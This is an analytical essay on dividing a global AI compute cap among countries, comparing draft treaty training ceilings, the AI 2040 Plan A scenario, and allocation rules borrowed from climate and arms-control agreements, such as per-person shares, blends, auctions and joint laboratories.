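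| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Speed banned above | Licence or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

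Miotti and Aguirre would allow training runs 1,000 times as large as Scher would. DeepSeek-R1 is far below their ceiling and below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for licensing a training run. A newcomer could therefore legally train a model of that size, though it might need a licence for a large chip cluster. Miotti would also require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, however much compute they use.

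The limits on speed could affect existing equipment more. If they apply to each cluster separately, the 100,000 H100s that xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 would just fit under Aguirre's limit but would be ten times over Miotti's. To comply with Miotti's limit, xAI might have to split the site into ten clusters. It would still own all the chips and could use them to serve customers, but it could not combine them for one large job.

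None of these ceilings depends on past holdings, but inspectors still need to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it needs large cooling equipment. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container and looks ordinary from outside. In Epoch AI's data, perhaps a million chips have no known owner. If inspectors miss 50,000 chips in one country, that country can use them in secret. Unlike a mistake in a baseline, however, this error doesn't change any other country's legal limit.

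### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the proposal modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow only states with certified regulation of frontier AI to import advanced chips. Certification would depend on a state's rules, so a country with 5,000 chips could qualify as easily as one with 5 million.

Under an import rule, a state that lost its certificate could keep using its installed chips but couldn't import better ones. Its share of the world's compute would shrink quickly, as it would under the fixed cap in the AI Diffusion Framework. A state with its own chip factories would lose much less. The United States would also need a certificate if the rule applied to everyone, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips that American companies design. A latecomer's position would therefore depend heavily on who issued the certificates.

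### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a long scenario about a deal between the United States and China. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies wait until 2040 to build superintelligence, which they would have built in 2030 without the deal.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba continue to train models and sell access to them, but under a ceiling on the models' capabilities. The two countries have the same ceiling and raise it together. Alexander says the deal would appeal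 to China because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie" would help it.

A common ceiling on capabilities doesn't determine how many chips each country gets. Tom Davidson gives figures for this in a footnote to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Chips in "cold storage" | 80% | 8% | 12% |

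Davidson presents the 2040 figures as part of the scenario. They may be an outcome the AI Futures Project expects rather than shares the deal assigns.

In either case, the United States could keep all its chips while its share fell. Davidson calculates that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the world had 100 units before the deal, it would have about a million in 2040. The United States would go from 80 units to 350,000 and China from 8 to 200,000. The United States would then have less than twice as much compute as China, whereas baseline quotas would have kept it at ten times as much.

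Under Plan A, each side can destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide, quotes this as the reason for putting America's new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China's in Canada. The 35% for the United States must count chips by owner, because many of them would be in Mongolia.

The stored chips are safe from this destruction and are divided between the countries in the same proportions as chips were before the deal. If both sides destroyed everything else, the American advantage would return to 10 to 1. Existing holdings are therefore the baseline for what each country keeps if the deal fails. This could matter a great deal, because Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the plan's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse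 or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Davidson worries about the opposite case, in which the deal fails and nobody destroys anything. China would then have far more compute relative to the United States than it has today, and it would know the same methods, because Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms. He would like a version that better preserves the present balance, though China could object that this would keep it in second place. Friedman argues more generally that the plan relies on a shared interest, which is not the same as a bargain that both sides would have reason to keep.

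Davidson also leans towards starting with a different kind of slowdown, in which governments ban new compute and chip factories and let software improve slowly. A contributor commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a similar approach, with heavy restrictions on the supply of compute. If nobody could add chips, each country would be left with what it had when the ban began. The shares of 80%, 8% and 12% would last as long as the ban did, even though nobody had chosen a baseline or set quotas. Of the approaches described here, a ban on new chips would have the effect closest to grandfathering.

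Plan A says little about how countries would settle disputes over what to allow. In a passage quoted in the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, governments ban a training method if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. This resembles the ozone treaty's first voting rule, which gave more power to countries that consumed more of the controlled chemicals. The critique argues that countries would hesitate to sign a deal without knowing how it would resolve disagreements. A reply from the plan's authors defends the loose structure as better than the present situation and invites proposals for something more formal.

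Countries other than the United States and China would have even less influence. They could end up with 45% of the world's compute but have little say over how anyone uses it, and Alexander describes them as observers who don't quite have a vote. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and part of the wealth these create.

### Whether one ceiling favours incumbents

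A uniform ceiling arguably favours incumbents, even though the number is the same for everyone, because it applies to what parties do next and incumbents start with more chips and models. This argument is an inference from the drafts, and it is strongest for models.

Suppose an American company has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when the MIRI ceiling takes effect. An Indian company that starts the next day may use only 10^24, a hundredth as much. Better methods would normally close the gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the Indian company could catch up in a little over four years. But their draft also restricts research into such methods, because they would let increasingly capable models fit under the ceiling. The American company's advantage could therefore last as long as the agreement.

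The starting date would therefore work like the cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Companies would have a reason to finish large training runs before it, just as a future baseline year gives them a reason to buy chips. The Indian company could at least download DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which both took more compute to train than the ceiling allows and have published weights. But leading companies keep their best models private.

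Incumbents also have more chips for the training that remains legal. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about 12 days at full speed. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, could do 5,000 such runs at once if the inspectors approved them, while a university with 1,000 H100s could do one. Google could also serve far more customers with its existing models.

A ceiling on training doesn't stop this difference from growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, out of almost $1 trillion that companies and governments are spending on data centres worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten say the Scher and Al Ramiah proposals include caps on chip production. Such caps would slow the growth of the largest fleets but also make it harder for a latecomer to build one.

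Countries with established chip industries have a further advantage. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. This concentration makes it practical to track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track and would normally refuse to send chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Under this system, a country starting to make chips would need the inspectors' approval, which Taiwan and South Korea did not need when they built their industries.

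The opposing argument is that a ceiling below current practice restrains only those able to exceed it. A country without a large AI developer loses nothing when a treaty bans training runs it could not afford. OpenAI and Google would lose their next generation of models, which their investors are paying for. Scher and colleagues list among their agreement's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead". The AI Futures Project expects "strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies", which would be odd if the plan mainly protected them.

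How well this answer works depends on the height of the ceiling. If H100s run at half their peak speed and cost $2 an hour to rent, the computing for a training run would cost roughly:

| Ceiling | Cost of a run at the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher) | $1.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah) | $11 million |
| 10^27 FLOP (Miotti, Aguirre) | $1.1 billion |

Few companies outside the United States and China could spend $1.1 billion on one training run, so the highest ceiling would mostly restrain incumbents. It would affect more latecomers over time as chips became cheaper. But many companies and some universities in India or Brazil could already pay more than $1.1 million, so the MIRI ceiling would stop them from training models that incumbents were free to train a year earlier.

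The lowest ceiling is probably the safest, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. It also makes existing models more valuable, since nobody can legally replace them with larger ones. Latecomers might still accept it if they could use those models on secure terms. Plan A would make new models available to everyone in the world, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, to countries that join.

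Incumbents could also reduce their advantage by accepting limits first. In an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He expects the American rules to slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

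## Other ways to divide a compute cap

The table below applies several rules to the four-party example with a cap of 50 units. Suppose that A, the large incumbent, has 4% of the world's people, its rival B 17%, the latecomer C 18%, and R, the remaining countries, 61%. These are close to the real shares of the United States, China, India and everyone else.

| Rule | A | B | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
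| Holdings before the cap | 75 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Past holdings | 37.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Equal shares per person | 2 | 8.5 | 9 | 30.5 |
| Even blend of past holdings and population | 19.75 | 7.25 | 4.75 | 18.25 |
| Economic output | 13 | 8.5 | 2 | 26.5 |
| Parity between A and B | 21.75 | 21.75 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Uniform ceiling of 12.5 | 12.5 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The row for economic output assumes that the four parties produce 26%, 17%, 4% and 53% of the world's output, roughly the real shares of the same countries. The last row shows what each party would hold on the first day, when only A would be above the ceiling.

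A does best when quotas follow past holdings. The other three do at least as well under every other rule, so they would outvote A if each party had one vote. But if A refused to sign, the cap would cover only a quarter of the world's compute. Grübler and Fujii (1992) found a similar conflict over greenhouse gases and concluded that no single criterion could satisfy every principle of fairness.

Most of these rules come from climate policy or arms control, and applying them to compute is an inference.

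### Equal shares per person

The simplest alternative divides the cap among countries in proportion to their populations. In climate policy, the idea goes back at least to the Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain. In *Global warming in an unequal world* (1991), they described making developing countries share the blame for climate change as "environmental colonialism" and proposed tradable permits. The French association Global Chance explains that tradable quotas per person would give poor countries the money to buy clean technology. Kverndokk, in *Tradeable CO2 Emission Permits*, compared several ways to distribute permits and also recommended doing so by population.

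Dividing the cap by population fully answers the objection that everyone has an equal claim. It requires only a census, and no country can get a larger quota by buying chips before a deadline. Critics of the climate version worried that governments would encourage births to get more permits, so supporters suggested fixing a base year for population. That is also a baseline, but a country can buy chips much faster than it can increase its population.

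The difficulty is that A would have to shut down 73 of its 75 units. Even B would lose 3.5. C and R would have the right to run 39.5 units but own only 13. If they couldn't buy chips or sell their rights, more than half the cap would go unused.

The same rule is hard to apply even to carbon, which is spread much more evenly across countries than compute. Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, calculated how fast each region would have to cut its emissions for an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. With equal shares per person, Africa would need cuts of 1.4% a year and North America more than 15%. Carbon Brief's *How to divide up carbon budgets fairly* (2014) describes such high rates as unfeasible without trading. Even at 15% a year, A would need about 22 years to fall from 75 units to 2.

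### Whether population suits compute

A model trained in Virginia can serve people in both the United States and Nigeria, whereas petrol burned by one driver is no use to another. Training also takes the same amount of compute whether the model later has a million users or a billion. Suppose a good model takes 5 units to train. With equal shares per person, B and C could each train one. The roughly 190 countries in R would average 0.16 units each, so most of them could train nothing useful unless they pooled their shares.

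Running a model is different, because each extra user needs more compute. Population is a better guide to this need, though people differ in how much AI they can use. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% were online in 2023. Counting only internet users would match present demand more closely, but it would give countries less compute because they are poor, which is also latecomers' objection to baselines.

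Some countries also have reasons to train their own models. Dennis and colleagues point out that most leading models work best in English, and that local developers may care more about local diseases and farming methods. The number of models a country needs for this depends partly on how many languages its people speak. Papua New Guinea, for example, has about 10 million people and more than 800 languages.

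Population is also a poor guide to security. A government that fears a cyberattack looks at its rival's total compute. If A had 2 units and B had 8.5, equal compute per person would not reassure A's generals.

A treaty could use population to divide only the compute that serves the public, and set a separate, common ceiling on training. Inspectors would then have to tell the two uses apart, and companies could disguise training as customer work.

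### Blending past holdings with population

Raupach and Davis propose a compromise with a single adjustable number, w. Applied to compute, their formula is:

quota = total cap × [(1 − w) × share of past holdings + w × share of population]

Shares depend only on past holdings at w = 0 and only on population at w = 1. At w = 0.5, A's share is the average of 75% and 4%, or 39.5%, which gives it 19.75 units. Each increase of 0.1 in w takes 3.55 units from A and gives 2.45 to R, 0.85 to C and 0.25 to B. A keeps more than half the cap until w reaches about 0.35, and B overtakes A at about 0.83.

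The formula is attractive mainly because a small sacrifice by a large party can help a small one a great deal. For carbon, Raupach and Davis found that moving from shares based on past emissions to an even blend would require North America to cut emissions about 30% faster and allow Africa to cut them about 70% more slowly.

Compute is more concentrated than carbon emissions, so the incumbent would lose more from the same move. C's quota would rise from 0.5 to 4.75, but A's would fall by almost half. A country can also spread its carbon cuts over decades, because a carbon budget covers all future emissions together, whereas a cap on chips applies from a particular date.

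A blend partly meets the objections about equal claims and development. It also helps B beyond the 1.25 extra units, because A's allocation would fall from 6.25 times B's to about 2.7 times. A might accept a low value of w to bring more countries into the treaty. With w at 0.1, A would keep almost 34 units.

### Contraction and convergence

The Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, developed a version of this compromise in which the shares change over time. Countries start with quotas equal to their current emissions. The world total then shrinks (contraction), while each country's share moves towards an equal amount per person by an agreed date (convergence).

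*C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from a climate policy review for the Australian government, says that India promoted the plan. Supporters writing on the New Zealand news site Scoop say that it was the African countries' official position in climate talks for ten years and that they proposed it again in Nairobi in 2006.

For compute, w would rise from 0 to 1 over the agreed period. If the period were 20 years and the cap stayed at 50, A would have 28.6 units after five years and C would have 2.6. After ten years, each party would have the same quota as under the even blend. B would overtake A after about 16.5 years.

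This answers the objection about permanence, because latecomers know when the incumbent's advantage will end. It could also suit an incumbent that considers the next few years the most dangerous, since A would keep more than half the cap for seven years. A would have to halve its holdings at the start, but its quota would then fall by 1.8 units a year, less than 5% of the initial 37.5. If chips last five years, A could meet these later cuts by replacing fewer old ones.

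Latecomers would take the larger risk, because A would get most of its benefits early and could leave before B caught up. Japan similarly gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty when the ratios no longer suited it.

A rising cap might help keep A in the treaty. If the cap grew from 50 to 1,000 units over the 20 years, A's final share of 4% would be 40 units, slightly more than its first quota. Its quota would peak at just over 100 units before falling to that level, so A would still face large cuts in the final years. World compute would grow by 16% a year, far more slowly than it does now. But the treaty would then depend on 1,000 units being safe.

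### Need and capacity

As described earlier, Knight thought poor countries should first get what they need to develop. A treaty could follow this view by reserving part of the cap for basic services. Suppose it reserves 10 of the 50 units and divides them by population, then divides the other 40 by past holdings. A gets 30.4 units, B 6.5, C 2.2 and R 10.9, the same as under the blended formula with w at 0.2.

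Negotiators would still arrive at the number differently, because under a blend they bargain over w, while under a reserve they have to estimate how much compute a hospital or a school needs. The argument for starting from needs is that a shortage does most harm where people lose necessities. But nobody knows how much compute these services need, the amount changes whenever software improves, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its needs.

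A country's capacity can justify either a smaller or a larger quota. Some climate proposals expect rich countries to make larger cuts because they can better afford them. By that reasoning, A should give up the most compute. But rich countries also have more of the engineers, electricity and businesses that make compute useful, which could justify giving them larger quotas.

The row for economic output follows the second interpretation. It gives A 13 units and C only 2. Much of the gain goes to R, which includes rich countries such as Germany and Japan that have little compute for the size of their economies. These countries would probably be the rule's strongest supporters, and India would have little reason to support it.

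Raupach and Davis tried replacing past emissions with economic output in their formula and found only a moderate effect, because rich countries tend to have high emissions. The change would matter much more for compute. Weighting output and population equally would give A 7.5 units, compared with 19.75 when past holdings count for half.

### Parity and a uniform ceiling

Another option, drawn from arms control, is to give each country the same limit. Japan asked for a common upper limit on navies in 1934, and the New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Equal limits spare countries the insult of being officially ranked second, and they are easy to explain to the public.

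In the example, C and R keep their quotas from past holdings, and A and B split the remaining 43.5 units equally. This fully meets B's objection to permanent inferiority. But A would have to give up 71% of its compute while B added 9.75 units. A would probably sign only if it expected B to catch up soon anyway, or feared an uncontrolled race more than a tie.

C and R would lose half their compute, while B would nearly double its holdings. India could reasonably ask why it should give up compute to make the United States and China equal. Compute per person would still be unequal, with A having more than four times as much as B.

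A uniform ceiling sets the same limit for every country. Most draft AI agreements set such ceilings on individual training runs, but here the ceiling applies to a country's total holdings. At 12.5 units, A would lose 83% of its compute, B and R could each grow by half a unit, and C could grow more than twelvefold. A latecomer would have plenty of room to grow, and nobody would have to measure past holdings except to find out who was above the limit.

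However, R is a group of roughly 190 countries. If each could hold 12.5 units, the world could legally hold more than 2,400 units, so the ceiling would no longer enforce a cap of 50. To guarantee the cap, the treaty would have to set the ceiling at about 0.26 units per country. The United States and Malta would then have the same quota, which no incumbent would accept.

### Auctions and trading between states

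An international body could also auction the 50 units each year, as some US economists wanted to do with CFC allowances for companies. It wouldn't need a baseline to set the shares, but it would have to decide who gets the money.

Suppose each unit sells for $2 billion a year and the parties buy the same amounts as they would have received under the past-holdings rule. If the body pays the $100 billion back according to population, the results are:

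| Party | Units bought | Payment | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5 | $75 billion | $4 billion | pays $71 billion |
| B | 6 | $12 billion | $17 billion | receives $5 billion |
| C | 0.5 | $1 billion | $18 billion | receives $17 billion |
| R | 6 | $12 billion | $61 billion | receives $49 billion |

If the refunds were based on past holdings instead, A would get all its money back and C would gain nothing. Under an auction, the parties would therefore argue about which baseline to use for dividing the money instead of the compute.

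Free tradable quotas can lead to the same outcome. If A started with its equal share of 2 units and bought 35.5 more at $2 billion each, it would also pay $71 billion. This is the efficiency argument described earlier, and it is why Kverndokk can treat efficiency and justice as separate problems.

Equal tradable quotas meet the objection about equal claims, and the money from selling quota could help C develop. By buying quota, A could keep half its present compute instead of falling to 2 units. A might prefer this to an untradable equal share, but it would much rather get 37.5 units free. Raupach and Davis call it an open question whether countries would ever make such payments on a large scale. American voters might be especially reluctant if some of the money went to China.

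Trading has risks for A too. B could buy rights from C and R and overtake it, so A would probably insist on limiting how many rights any party could acquire. C could also regret selling its rights permanently for a low price. If C leased them for a year at a time instead, it would earn money now and could use the rights itself once it had more electricity and data centres. But B or C might refuse to lease to A in a crisis, and A would then have to switch off chips that its hospitals and companies relied on.

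### Headroom for latecomers

A treaty could keep quotas based on past holdings but set aside part of the cap for countries that start with little. The ozone treaty's allowance of 0.3 kg per person and the European carbon market's reserve for new plants both gave latecomers similar room.

Suppose the reserve is 5 of the 50 units. Dividing the other 45 by past holdings would give A 33.75 units, B and R 5.4 each, and C 0.45. If C's hospitals and schools needed 4 units, C could draw 3.55 from the reserve and leave 1.45 for countries in R. A would lose 3.75 units to the reserve. If the parties used the blended formula instead, they would need a w of about 0.41 to give C 4 units, and A would lose almost 15.

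Headroom is therefore a way to meet the development objection without taking much from incumbents. An incumbent would have good reason to agree, because it would give up a tenth of its quota and could gain many new members for the treaty. The reserve wouldn't make the shares equal or give B a way to catch up.

The parties would have to agree on who qualifies. China counted as a developing country under the ozone treaty, but the United States would hardly accept it as a needy latecomer in AI. A limit such as 1 unit per 1% of the world's population would exclude A but admit B. An absolute limit of 5 units could exclude B and admit C, but it might also admit a group of rich small countries.

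Unused headroom causes another dispute. If A could use it until C was ready, A might resist giving it back. Leaving it unused would waste compute, although it would also slow AI development a little. A compromise would be to lease the unused units for one year and spend the proceeds on electricity and data centres in qualifying countries.

### Expiry and review dates

An expiry date or a review changes how long the first shares last. Many AI proposals already include reviews of training limits, because a given number of FLOP becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one proposal for governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the compute threshold. Another proposal is to revise it every couple of months.

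Those reviews concern how much compute a training run may use. A review of national shares would be much more contentious, because one party can gain only if another loses. The result would probably depend on what happens when the parties fail to agree.

Suppose the first quotas last five years. If they then continue automatically, A can keep 37.5 units by blocking every change. If they expire, B can threaten to let the treaty end, and everyone may start buying chips in preparation. The treaty could instead specify the next step, for example by raising w to 0.25 after five years unless the parties chose another value. A's quota would then fall to 28.6 units and B's would rise to 6.6.

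The automatic step answers the objection about permanence better than a promise to hold talks. It also gives no one a reason to build extra compute before the review, because the formula still uses the original baseline. An incumbent might accept it in return for a large share during the first five years. But if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected, A might argue that this was the wrong time to shift compute to its rivals.

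### A jointly run facility

Countries could also run some of the compute together. Scholefield and colleagues describe three proposals that would allow the most advanced development only in an international laboratory:

| Proposed laboratory | Work reserved for it |
|---|---|
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Training above 10^23 FLOP |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Training above 10^24 FLOP |
| International joint AI lab | Development above a "tolerable" level of risk |

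Under the second proposal, a new model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would have to be trained at the Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The laboratory would be limited to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP per model, so nobody could train a model above that limit.

In the four-party example, each party could give a fifth of its quota to a shared facility, which would then have 10 units. A would keep 30 units, B 4.8, C 0.4 and R 4.8. If the facility rented out computer time by population, C would get another 1.8 units. If it used all 10 units to train one model and gave every member access, C would benefit from a model trained with 25 times as much compute as C has left. No other rule in the comparison gives a small country so much without taking the same benefit from another party.

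Members would still need their own compute to run the model, so A could serve 75 times as many users as C. They would also have to agree on who could see the weights, which customers to refuse and where to build the facility. Dennis and colleagues compare pooled compute with CERN, the European physics laboratory. Publishing a physics measurement carries little danger, but a powerful model could help someone attack a power grid.

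A joint facility meets the permanence objection for advanced training, because no country would own the leading model. It partly meets the equal-claims objection if members have equal access and a real vote. An incumbent would lose the most, since its companies would have to stop their largest training runs. An incumbent would be more willing to join if it hosted the facility or had a veto, but either arrangement would make the facility less attractive to everyone else.

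### Access or payments in place of chips

An incumbent could keep its chips and share what they produce. Dennis and colleagues divide such benefit sharing into three kinds: resources such as compute and training data, access to finished AI systems, and money. They don't propose national compute quotas, and they leave open whether countries should receive AI resources in proportion to population.

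Suppose A keeps its quota of 37.5 units but promises C the use of 3.5 of them. C would then have the 4 units it needs, including its own 0.5. A would give up about as much computing as it would with a reserve for latecomers, but the chips would stay in its data centres. This could answer the development objection quickly, because C wouldn't have to build power stations and data centres first.

C would still depend on A. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country might build its public services around a foreign AI system and then face demands to change its policies or lose access. To reduce this danger, a treaty could require several suppliers, or place some of the promised chips in C. The second option would protect C better, but A would fear that someone might use the chips to train a dangerous model.

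Subsidies for finished AI systems would be easier to control than chips. In early 2025, using one leading model to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) and produce another million cost about $18. Doing this every month would have cost the equivalent of 9% of average monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. AI companies could charge less in poor countries, as some software companies do, but richer customers could disguise their location to get the lower price. Prices for a given level of ability have also fallen quickly even without subsidies.

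Money is more flexible, because C could spend it on teachers instead of AI. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or set up an international fund to own shares in AI companies. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. A legally binding promise would be worth more to C than a voluntary one, because few companies would willingly hand over such large sums once they had earned them.

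The record of foreign aid gives latecomers reason to be cautious. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved less than $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund shows that rich countries can pay when they want others to join an agreement, but its budget was small compared with the cost of large data centres.

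Incumbents have stronger reasons to accept benefit sharing than to accept most changes to the quotas. They could gain customers and allies, and make access conditional on inspections and safety rules. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that a country may be less eager to race if it expects a share of the winner's gains. But sharing the technology itself could have the opposite effect, because a country too far behind to compete might decide it now had a chance of winning.

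For China, access to AI models is a weak substitute for a larger quota. It already has advanced AI companies and would not want its army or government to depend on models that Washington could switch off. Payments would not remove that fear. India or Kenya might accept an unequal compute quota in return for reliable access and enough money, but China would probably also demand a date by which its quota would rise.
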